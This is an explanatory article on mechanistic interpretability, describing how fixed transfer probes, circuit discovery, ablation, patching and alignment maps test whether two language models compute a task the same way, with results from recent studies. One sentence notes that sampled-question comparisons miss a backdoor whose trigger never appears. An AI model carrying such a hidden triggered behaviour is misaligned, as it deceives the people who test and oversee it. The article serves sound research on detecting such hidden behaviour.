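# Testing whether two trained networks compute the same function internally with fixed transfer probes

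## What the test asks and what "the same computation" can mean

A fixed transfer probe tests whether two trained neural networks do a task the same way internally. Researchers have already worked out how the first network does the task, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. They choose a small set of questions and interventions beforehand, then put the questions to both networks and use the interventions to alter the internal workings of both. The test belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms behind a neural network's behaviour.

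Analyzing a large network takes a lot of time and resources, which is one reason to test whether a smaller one works the same way. If it does, an analysis of the small network can stand for both, as Sun and Toneva (2026) point out in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) reports partial success in applying findings from a small language model to a larger one. The findings help predict which parts of the larger model matter, mostly when the two models belong to the same family and differ little in size.

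The other reason is that analyses go out of date. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) observe in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that developers keep training and adjusting their models, whereas most studies of internal mechanisms cover a single snapshot. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that when researchers find a mechanism in GPT-2 Small, a much-studied early language model, they usually do not know whether it exists in the next larger model, in a copy trained from a different random starting point, or at an earlier stage of the same training run.

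### The parts of a network

Most of the networks are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way for a particular input are its activations. Its weights are set during training and stay the same for every input.

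Each layer typically contains several attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For example, a head might copy a name from early in a sentence to the position where the network predicts the next word. The MLP layer then works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's list of numbers by a matrix of weights, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries between the two matrices are called neurons. Heads and MLP layers exchange results through the residual stream, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens to an information highway. Each part reads from the stream and adds its output to what is already there. Because the outputs add up, a head in layer 2 can directly influence a part in layer 9, and one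 can draw the network as a graph, with the parts as nodes and their influences on each other as edges.

A circuit is a subset of that graph's components and connections that reproduces most of the network's behaviour on a stated task. The number of components to choose from depends on how finely the network is divided. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five models that have between 234 and 1,188 components if one counts attention heads and whole MLP layers, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if one counts individual MLP neurons. Two people can therefore find quite different circuits for the same task in the same network without either making a mistake.

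The standard worked example is indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the network should continue with "Mary". To test a proposed circuit, Tigges and colleagues run the network on this sentence but replace the activations on every connection outside the circuit with those from a second sentence, in which Mary gives the drink and the right answer is "John". If the network still favours "Mary", the circuit is faithful, meaning that it behaves as the whole network does when run more or less on its own. Faithfulness comes in degrees, and Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full network's performance. They note that such circuits often contain less than 5% of the network's connections.

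### Removing a part and swapping it

Ablation, one of the two main operations used below, removes a component's contribution to see what breaks. The crudest version sets the component's activation to zero. A slightly better one sets it to its average over many inputs, since zero has no special meaning inside a network (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

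Activation patching is more selective and takes three runs. In the clean run, the network receives "The Colosseum is in" and outputs "Rome". In the altered run, it receives "The Louvre is in", and the experimenter records the activations. In the patched run, the network receives the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter replaces one component's activation with the one recorded from the Louvre prompt. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The experimenter can also do the reverse and insert a clean activation into the altered run. The first direction tests whether the network needs the component's original activation to keep its answer, and the second tests whether that activation is enough to restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the results can differ.

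Patching detects only what differs between the two sentences. If the activations come from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum, the experiment locates where the network keeps track of language, but it may not reveal where the network recalls cities. So the pairs of questions in a transfer probe determine which part of the computation it can examine.

### The test in five steps

With these tools the test runs as follows.

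1. Recover a circuit for the task in the first network and check that it is faithful.
2. Match each part of that circuit to a candidate part in the second network. The rule that pairs them up is the alignment map.
3. Choose the questions, usually a few templates filled with different names or numbers, together with the interventions to go with them, and fix both before seeing how the second network responds.
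4. Intervene on the matched parts in both networks, by ablation or by patching.
5. Score how closely the effects agree, and compare the score with scores from pairs of networks where the right answer is already clear.

Fixing the questions in advance matters because the second step leaves a lot of freedom. A researcher who can revise both the matching and the questions after seeing the results will eventually find a combination under which the two networks agree.

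Comparing weights cannot settle whether two networks compute the same function, because very different weights can produce the same function. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* that swapping two units in a hidden layer and adjusting the surrounding weights to match leaves the network's function unchanged. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) present a measure that is unaffected by such changes and needs no test questions. However, it applies only to networks with a modified architecture, and they doubt that an equivalent for ordinary networks could be calculated with a manageable amount of computation. Ordinary transformers must therefore be compared on sampled questions. A known limitation of this method is that it misses a backdoor, a behaviour trained into a network to appear only when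 a particular trigger is present, if none of the questions contains the trigger.

### Transfer probes and linear probes

"Transfer probe" is not a settled term, and both words have other uses. In interpretability, a "probe" is usually a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a network's activations. A linear probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that researchers need to consider carefully what they can conclude from presence alone.

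Linear probes can also be transferred between models, which adds to the confusion. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) takes a classifier fitted to one model and applies its decision rule unchanged to another. On mathematics problems, a classifier trained on one model's partly written solutions predicted whether another model's solution would be correct, with a calibrated score of 78.0, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A comparable classifier trained on the second model scored 3.8 points higher. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a linear probe can be transferred between models through a space of concepts they share. Successful transfer is good evidence that two models hold similar information in a similar arrangement, but it doesn't show what either model does with that information.

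The terminology around "transfer" is also inconsistent. Bali and colleagues call much the same question circuit universality, while other papers call it circuit transfer or cross-model comparison. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) defines its "transfer coefficient" as the share of edges that two circuits have in common, with no intervention on the second network. This measure is much weaker than its name suggests. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits from a single model under different input conditions and found almost no correlation between how many edges two circuits shared and how well one performed the other's function.

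### Four senses of sameness

*What, Where, and How* (2026) argues that most of the literature treats universality as one yes-or-no question, although it has several parts that can have different answers. The most useful division for a transfer probe is in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), which separates four senses in which networks can be alike.

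Functional sameness means that the networks give the same outputs for the same inputs. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) explains that this is the weakest sense, because infinitely many algorithms give identical answers on any finite set of inputs. Algorithmic sameness means that the networks reach those outputs by the same steps, such as using the same method to sort a list. Representational sameness means that they hold the same information internally. For instance, both might keep track of how far into the text they are. Implementation sameness means that individual heads or neurons in the two networks have specialised in the same jobs. Gurnee and colleagues add that all four are usually matters of degree.

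Sun and Toneva give a small example in which networks can be the same in one of the first two senses but not the other. The task is to say whether a list of *n* numbers contains each of 1 to *n* exactly once. For *n* = 3, the list 3, 1, 2 passes and the list 1, 2, 2 fails. A network can solve this by sorting the list and checking whether the result is 1, 2, 3. It can also look for duplicates, because a list of three permitted numbers with no repeats must contain all three. Sun and Toneva hand-built six transformers for lists of ten numbers, four that sort and two that look for duplicates by counting, and generated a hundred variants of each. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate, so their answers are nearly the same even though the two groups use different methods. The two groups also differ in congruity, Sun and Toneva's measure based on internal activations.

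An intervention could expose the difference. Suppose a sorting network has read 3, 1, 2 and internally holds the sorted list 1, 2, 3. If we overwrite the first entry with a 2 taken from another run, the list becomes 2, 2, 3, and the network should now reject it. A counting network need not hold a sorted list anywhere, so there may be nothing to overwrite. This is the main argument for intervening instead of just comparing answers.

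The reverse case, in which the steps are the same but the parts differ, occurs in real language models. Tigges and colleagues studied snapshots of the Pythia models from throughout training and saw attention heads lose a function that other heads then took over, while the overall algorithm for indirect object identification stayed the same. Gurnee and colleagues compared neuron activations over 100 million tokens in five existing copies of GPT-2 that differed only in random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights. Only 1–5% of neurons had a close counterpart in the other copies. A test that required neurons to match would therefore fail nearly every pair of networks, including pairs that most people would want to call the same.

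Whether two networks take "the same steps" depends on how finely one describes a step. Networks trained on modular addition (adding as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 gives 2) fall into kinds nicknamed clocks and pizzas, whose neurons behave differently in detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out one abstract procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) likewise finds that such networks tend to share a common route from internal representation to output. A clock and a pizza are therefore the same at one level of description but different at a finer one. For this reason, Sun and Toneva avoid the word "algorithm" and speak of "interpretations", which are always relative to a chosen level of detail. Anyone who runs a transfer probe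 also has to choose a level, and should state it.

### Trott's axes of correspondence

The four senses distinguish kinds of likeness, but a researcher comparing two circuits also needs to know which properties to compare. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) proposes five axes along which circuits in different models might correspond. He borrows the idea from neuroscientists, who compare cells by function, wiring and development because they cannot expect any two brains to match cell by cell.

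| Axis | What one compares | A claim of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | what the components do | heads that do X exist in all the models |
| Positional | where they sit, in absolute or relative depth | heads that do X sit about halfway up |
| Developmental | when they appear in training | heads that do X appear after 2 billion tokens |
| Relational | how they connect to other components | heads that do X come one layer after heads that do Y |
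| Configurational | where they lie in the space of weights or activations | heads that do X occupy the same region of weight space |

The table leaves out a head's number within its layer because the numbering is arbitrary. A finding about layer 4, head 2 in one model gives no information about layer 4, head 2 in another.

Trott tested two of the axes on a very simple component, the attention head that attends to the previous token. He measured such heads in nine random seeds of each of four Pythia sizes. They appeared at very similar times, around 1,000 training steps or 2 billion tokens, but their positions varied more. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. He measured only where the heads attend and did not intervene on them, so the study supports claims about when and where the pattern arises but does not test its role in the models'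 predictions.

In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott calls the functional axis the minimal standard, and probably the only strictly necessary one, for saying that two circuits do the same thing. His criterion is that knocking out each circuit changes each model's behaviour in a similar way, which is close to what a transfer probe measures. He uses "functional" more broadly than Gurnee and colleagues do, to cover the effects of interventions as well as plain answers. Meeting this criterion doesn't show that two circuits take the same steps, and Trott notes that different systems often perform the same computation in different ways. He treats the other axes as further evidence that can raise confidence in a match. Some of that evidence is easy to get, because a researcher who has matched the parts already knows their positions and can inspect their connections. Developmental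 evidence is harder to get because it requires snapshots from training, which most models come without.

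## Recovering a circuit stable enough to compare

A transfer probe starts from the circuit found in the first network, so any error in that circuit carries over into every later step. Early researchers found circuits by hand, patching one component after another and tracing the effects back from the output. Most now use an automated search, which is easy enough to repeat, but a second search for the same task in the same network often returns a substantially different circuit.

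### How an automated search prunes a network

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced a search called ACDC. The researcher supplies a graph of the network, a task with pairs of clean and altered prompts, and a threshold. ACDC tests the connections, or edges, one at a time. It replaces the activation an edge carries with the one from the altered prompt and measures how much the network's output changes. If the change is below the threshold, ACDC removes the edge and tests the next one in the network that remains. The edges left at the end are the circuit.

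A common measure of the change is KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of output probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit whose output differs more from the full network's. For example, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used a threshold of about 0.00025 on a Pythia model with 410 million parameters and kept about 4% of its 80,581 edges.

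ACDC is slow because it reruns the network for every edge it tests. Faster methods estimate the importance of all edges at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each activation. Edge attribution patching does this with only two forward passes and one backward pass (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*). The researcher then keeps the edges with the highest scores. A more accurate variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradients over several steps between the altered prompt and the clean one.

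The faster methods do not always find a working circuit. On the copying task described below, EAP-IG circuits kept only 2–15% of the larger Pythia models' accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size kept 79–99%. Yet EAP-IG has the best average score on MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods, so neither method is better in every case.

### Why a second run returns a different circuit

Redundancy is one cause of unstable circuits. Suppose a network carries a name to the end of a sentence by two routes, and either is enough alone. Removing the first route barely changes the output, so the search discards it. The second route is then indispensable, so the search keeps it. If the search had tested the routes in the opposite order, it would have kept the first. Slightly different prompts can also change which route it keeps.

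Sampling adds more variation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treat a circuit as an estimate from limited data. An edge's score is its average effect over a sample of prompts, and they found that this effect varies widely from prompt to prompt even when they calculated it exactly. A new sample shifts the averages, so edges near the cut-off move in or out of the circuit. In GPT-2 Small and two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, circuits were unstable under nearly every change they tried, including resampled prompts, paraphrases and different search settings.

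Some of the variation comes from the network itself. Wu and colleagues recovered a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about subject-verb agreement (e.g. "the book on the table is" but "the books on the table are"). In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. A search that averages over both templates therefore blends two circuits into one. Wu and colleagues also propose a better scoring rule, which makes circuits at least as stable when the prompts are resampled but does not remove the difference between templates.

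The recovered circuit also depends on the analyst's choices. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched GPT-2 Small for its indirect object identification circuit under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published implementations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. The circuits agreed on which examples they got right barely more than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

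This result is alarming, but the comparison includes some very poor circuits. A third of them had only ten edges, and average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% across circuit sizes. Still, Mahale found kappa below 0.05 at every size, so the tiny circuits cannot fully explain the result. The study covers one model and one task.

Better methods can reduce some of this instability. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports a procedure for finding circuits in image classifiers. Circuits from runs with different random seeds overlapped by more than 0.95, even for the ten least stable image classes. Overlap is the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, so 1 means identical circuits. The experiment varied only the seed, not the many settings that Mahale varied.

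### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Unstable circuits would matter less if they all did the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this on a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten distractors, and then the first five words again. The network should continue with the sixth word, as "D" should follow "A B C D … A B C". In the altered prompt, random words replace the repeated five, so the network has nothing to copy.

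The researchers kept this rule fixed and varied how common the words were. They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the Pythia models' training text, with 703 lowercase words in each band and the same mix of word lengths. A fifth condition mixed the bands in proportion to natural frequency. For each condition, they drew three fresh sets of prompts and ran ACDC on each. Repeating this for five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, produced 75 circuits. They set the pruning threshold once for each model, using the mixed condition, so that it would not favour any band.

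The circuits captured most of the behaviour. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full network's accuracy on its own band. Removing a circuit's edges from the network reduced accuracy to 0.44% or less.

In all five models, however, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more, edge by edge, than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable. Someone comparing the diagrams might conclude that the network copies rare words by one mechanism and common words by another.

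The repeated extractions cast doubt on that conclusion. In the smallest model, 68–73% of edges recurred in all three extractions from the same band, but in the largest only 21–27% did. Only 1–2% of the edges that appeared in just one band recurred in all three extractions. Yet a circuit was about as accurate on another extraction's prompts as on the prompts used to extract it.

The researchers also tested whether the band-specific edges helped their own band in particular. They started from a core of edges found in all five conditions, added the edges specific to one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others.

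| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

Edges found only for rare words therefore help almost as much with common words. The small advantage on the home band disappeared when the researchers set the removed activations to zero instead of taking them from the altered prompt. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because zeroing also reduced the three largest models' accuracy to near zero, which left little room for a difference to show.

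A shared core of edges accounts for nearly all of the full circuits' performance if edges don't have to appear in every condition to be included. Edges found in all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Including edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in the four larger models.

Another test did not depend on the extracted circuits. The researchers inserted residual-stream activations from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the network then gave the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band worked equally well. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement also produced circuits that differed in structure but worked across bands.

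The circuits are not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common ones, but circuits from the common bands were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones, a difference that a one-way comparison would miss. The rare-word circuits probably transfer better because they are larger and contain most of the edges in the others.

This result is also in some tension with Mahale's. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78–93% of examples, but two circuits that are each right 90% of the time would match on 82% by chance. The shared core and the swapped activations are stronger evidence for a single mechanism. Both results can be correct, because Mahale varied far more of the search. Circuits may be interchangeable when one well-tuned search produces them, but not across every defensible choice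 of settings.

### A control with two different rules

A test that always reports "same mechanism" would also have given these results. The researchers therefore built a positive control in which they knew there were two mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that begin with a cue. Under one cue, the network must find an earlier occurrence of a token in the prompt and copy the token that followed it. Under the other, it must ignore the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training.

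Seven of the ten networks learned both rules. The researchers then checked, without using ACDC, that the rules relied on different parts of the network. In six networks, removing the attention heads in the upper three layers damaged copying but not the memorised table, and removing the MLP layers there did the opposite.

Only those six went through the full procedure, which separated the rules in every case. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789 and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, compared with the 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The procedure can therefore detect a real difference when it is this clear, but it has not been tested on two mechanisms that compete within an ordinary pretrained model.

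### From one model to two

All of these comparisons are within a single model. That makes them easier, because both circuits consist of edges from the same network and a researcher can run either circuit on either set of prompts. Two separate networks share no edges until an alignment map matches their parts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* therefore doesn't show that two networks with different circuits compute in the same way.

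Repeated extractions from one network show how much difference to expect when the mechanism is the same. Two extractions from the 1.4-billion-parameter model, using the same search and the same word band, overlapped by only 0.385 on average. An overlap of 0.35 between matched circuits in two models is therefore little reason to think the models work differently. Researchers who enumerated every possible circuit in tiny networks likewise found many that performed the same task perfectly. Structural difference is weak evidence of a different mechanism unless it clearly exceeds the difference between repeated extractions from one network, and even then it needs support from a functional test.

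Structural similarity can also mislead. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work by Franco and colleagues in which the same attention head played the same broad role in indirect object identification but carried different internal signals depending on the sentence template.

### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

A circuit can appear more or less faithful depending on which edges the researcher leaves intact when testing it. Edge-level evaluation preserves only the edges that the search selected. Source-level evaluation is more lenient because it preserves all of a component's outgoing edges if the component has at least one edge in the circuit. For example, if a circuit includes one connection from a head in layer 2 to a head in layer 9, source-level evaluation also lets the layer 2 head send its output to every other later component, including those that the search had disconnected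 from it.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the edges common to all five conditions had an accuracy of 0.12–0.62 when scored at edge level and 0.51–0.99 at source level. The difference was 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest, where source-level scoring made an incomplete circuit look almost perfect.

A high source-level score supports a list of important components but gives little evidence about the connections between them. Two networks could both score high at source level while routing information differently. Using a transfer probe to claim that they take the same steps therefore requires edge-level scores for both.

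The choice of ablation also affects the score. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examined the best-known circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. In the original test, which replaced the outputs of components outside the circuit with averages, the circuit accounted for 87% of the network's preference for the right name. When the paper applied the replacements to individual edges instead, the median score rose well above 100%, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole network did. A difference in faithfulness between two networks is therefore uninformative unless both circuits went through the same test.

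### Parts that serve every task

A circuit can be stable and faithful but still reveal little about its task, because some parts of a network are necessary for almost every task. Li and Subramani therefore add two requirements. A circuit should be consistent, meaning that mostly the same parts recur across examples of the task, and specific, meaning that removing it harms its own task more than removing another task's circuit would.

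They tested both properties on six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the highest-scoring tenth of a network's parts. A task's circuit consisted of the parts selected in at least half of the examples.

With EAP-IG and whole components (attention heads and MLP layers), the circuits were consistent. In the median case, 88.6% of the parts selected for a single example belonged to the task's circuit. But the circuits were hardly specific to their tasks, since removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. With a second search method, the difference was 5.4 points. The main results come from removing parts by setting their activations to zero, but Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they used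 averages instead.

The circuits for different tasks largely consisted of the same parts. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six shared 14 MLP layers and three attention heads. One of these heads mostly attended to the beginning-of-text token. If a second network has counterparts to such components, removing them will also damage its performance on the task. A transfer probe would then indicate a match, even though the result shows only that both networks depend on their general-purpose parts.

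Circuits made of smaller parts, in this case individual MLP neurons, were far more specific, with a difference of 29.4 percentage points under EAP-IG. But in the median case, the task's circuit covered only 3.9% of the neurons selected for a single example. Learned features, which are patterns of activation extracted with a separate network, behaved much like neurons in the one model tested. Neurons are also hard to pair up between networks, as the comparison of GPT-2 copies showed.

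The search method affected the circuit more than the task did. Component circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, whereas the circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. A researcher who uses one method on the first network and another on the second may therefore mistake a difference between methods for a difference between networks.

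### The 2024 tests for a single circuit

Concern about the quality of published circuits is older than these studies. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a good circuit into statistical tests. Three of the tests are strict:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full network should be equally likely to outperform each other on a random example.
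- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of the rest of the network should have no statistical relation to the full network's performance.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing a randomly added edge that is presumed useless.

Two other tests are more lenient and compare the circuit with random ones. The sufficiency test checks whether the circuit reproduces the network's behaviour better than random circuits do, and the partial necessity test checks whether removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit.

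Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from a known program, so the true circuit was available, and both passed the strict tests. The other four came from trained transformers. The circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed independence and minimality, and the circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The two circuits from GPT-2 Small, for indirect object identification and for predicting a later year, failed all three tests.

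Those two circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network's edges. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the first and about 50% from the second with little loss of faithfulness. So an automated search may be working correctly even if it keeps different edges from such a circuit on each run.

These tests examine one circuit at a time. They do not check whether another extraction would return the same edges or whether the circuit is also used for unrelated tasks, so a circuit can score well on them and still be a poor starting point for a transfer probe.

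### What to do before comparing networks

The first step is to repeat the extraction in each network on fresh samples of prompts, with the same search method and the same rule for setting the threshold. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends at least three extractions, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. This can take a lot of compute, as the paper's 75 circuits took about 736 GPU hours. Different templates can activate different circuits, so it is safer to repeat the extraction within each template before combining results.

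The researcher can then keep the edges that recur in most extractions. Requiring an edge to appear in every extraction discards too much when a network has several usable routes. In the copying study, combining extractions by majority vote raised accuracy by about five percentage points. The combined circuit needs its own edge-level test, since edges that recur individually may not form a working circuit together.

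Repeating the search under different settings provides a further check. *CIRCUS* (2026) counts how often each edge appears across a range of settings and labels it core, contingent or noise. The labels depend on the settings included, so researchers should fix the range in advance, along with the probe's questions. The experiments cover only models with 1–2 billion parameters on short factual prompts.

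The last check is whether the circuit is specific to its task. The researcher removes the circuit and measures the damage to its own task and to several unrelated ones, then does the same with random sets of parts of the same size and type. If the unrelated tasks suffer as much as the circuit's own, the circuit needs narrowing before it goes into a probe. The researcher can split the circuit into parts that also appear in other tasks' circuits and parts that do not, then test each group separately. When Li and Subramani did this for addition, removing the unshared parts eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, removing the unshared parts damaged other tasks about as much as the task they came from, or more. Most circuits made of whole components may therefore fail this check, and finding a match for such a circuit in a second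 network would be weak evidence about the task.

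## Matching the circuit's parts to parts of the second network

Once the first network's circuit is stable, the researcher chooses which parts of the second network to compare it with and records the choice in an alignment map. With a strict map, which allows few pairings, the researcher can miss a real counterpart, but with a permissive one they can find an apparent counterpart in almost any network, even an untrained one. The maps below are ordered from strictest to most permissive.

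### Same position

The strictest map pairs each part with the part at the same position in the other network, so layer 4, head 2 maps to layer 4, head 2. This assumes that parts have kept the same functions since the two networks diverged, which is reasonable when one network is a lightly fine-tuned copy of the other. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* cites work by Prakash and colleagues in which fine-tuning often strengthened existing mechanisms instead of replacing them.

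The assumption is wrong for networks trained separately, because head numbers are arbitrary. It can also be wrong for two snapshots of one training run, because one head sometimes takes over another's function. In either case, the researcher would ablate an unrelated head in the second network and mistake a bad pairing for a different mechanism.

### Same measured role

A looser map pairs each part of the circuit with the part of the second network that behaves most like it. If the circuit contains a head that attends to the previous token, the map pairs it with the head in the second network that does this most strongly. This assumes that a counterpart exists and that the chosen measurement captures the behavior that matters.

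Bali and colleagues tested how well attention heads can be matched in this way. They took 26 small transformer designs with between 2 and 12 layers and trained each one from different random starting points, 50 times for the smaller designs and 5 times for the 12-layer ones. They then scored each head in one network.

1. Run a set of prompts and record the head's attention pattern, meaning how much each token attends to each earlier one.
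2. Compare this pattern with that of every head in the same layer of a retrained network, using cosine similarity (1 means that the patterns are identical up to scale), and average over the prompts.
3. Keep the score of the best-matching head.
4. Average these best scores over all the retrained networks. The result is the head's stability.

In a design with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was about 1.0 in layer 1 but only 0.70 in layer 5. The deeper designs all had this dip in the middle layers, and it grew with depth. Letting a head match heads in any layer of the other network raised the scores only slightly. Most heads still matched best with a head in the same layer, although those in the middle layers often matched one in a neighbouring layer.

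A high score does not always identify a unique counterpart. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in the early and late layers resemble other heads in their own layer. Several candidates may therefore fit almost equally well, making the choice close to arbitrary. The procedure also allows two heads to share one counterpart.

The score also depends on prompt length. Stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, which Bali and colleagues attribute to more varied interactions between tokens. Part of the drop may occur because the first token can attend only to itself, so all heads agree about it, and it counts for more in a short prompt. It is therefore sensible to use prompts of the same length as the probe's and to check how far the best match scores above the runner-up.

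Attention patterns show where a head reads from but not what it writes, so two heads could both attend to the previous token and copy different information from it. The heads that are hardest to match may also be important. In later layers, removing unstable heads, which are harder to match, tended to do more damage than removing stable ones, though the correlations were small and noisy.

Some designs are easier to match than others. Training with AdamW, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, made heads considerably more stable in the 8- and 12-layer designs and barely changed performance. The largest networks in the study had 124 million parameters, so the size of the dip in today's large models is unknown.

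A researcher can also define a part's role by the damage that ablating it causes. This becomes circular if the probe uses the same ablations and questions, because the researcher would be choosing the part that agrees best with the first network and then reporting that agreement as a finding.

### A learned assignment of components

Differentiable faithfulness alignment (DFA) trains the map instead of relying on a chosen measurement. It takes an importance score for every attention head and MLP layer in a small model on some task, then multiplies these scores by a matrix, W, to predict the importance of every head and MLP layer in a larger model. For Llama-3 models with one and three billion parameters, W has 528 rows, one for each component of the smaller model, and 700 columns, one for each component of the larger model.

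Training W relies on a soft form of patching. DFA converts each predicted score into a number *m* between 0 and 1 and runs the larger model on an altered prompt. It then replaces each component's activation with a blend:

*m* × (clean activation) + (1 − *m*) × (altered activation)

Training adjusts W until the output is close to the output for the clean prompt. A penalty on the average *m* prevents the trivial solution of restoring every component. The hardest test trains W on all tasks but one, then applies it to the task left out.

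To score a prediction, *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment* keeps a growing share of the top-ranked components, measures faithfulness at each size, and takes the area under the curve. An untrained random W scores about 0.25. Direct attribution, which the paper labels the upper bound, computes importance scores on the larger model itself. The table gives averages over six tasks (five for Qwen-2.5), and W is not trained on the task being scored.

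| Small model → larger model | Random W | Trained W | Direct attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3, 1B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3, 3B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B → 3B | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| GPT-2, small → medium | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
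| GPT-2, small → large | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| GPT-2, medium → large | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.47 |

The trained map from Llama-3 3B to 8B covers about 27% of the distance between the random baseline and direct attribution, and the map from Qwen-2.5 0.5B to 1.5B covers about 7%. The paper's recovery figures are higher because they don't subtract the baseline. On a multiple-choice task, for example, its best score for the Qwen pair is 0.30, compared with 1.07 for direct attribution, which it reports as 28% recovery. A random W would get 23% by the same calculation.

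The trained map beats the "upper bound" from Llama-3 1B to 3B, so the "upper bound" is not a true bound. The paper's explanation is that attribution works better on small models, so the small model supplies a cleaner signal. The training goal probably also helps, because DFA trains W on how the larger model responds to interventions, which is close to what the score measures. Training W to predict the larger model's attribution scores instead lowered the average from 0.44 to 0.31.

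Several controls on the 1B to 3B pair suggest that W uses information from the small model. Shuffling W's columns after training removed most of the benefit, and a fixed map based only on relative depth stayed at 0.25 on every task. Relative depth does not identify the right component, but it may still help narrow the search, because Bali and colleagues found that heads from different designs cluster by relative depth.

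The most informative control scrambles the small model's scores, so that W no longer receives the right score for each component. Scrambling reduced the result from 0.49 to 0.25 on subtraction, but only from 0.31 to 0.28 on indirect object identification. The map's modest success on the second task therefore depended little on information about which parts of the small model mattered.

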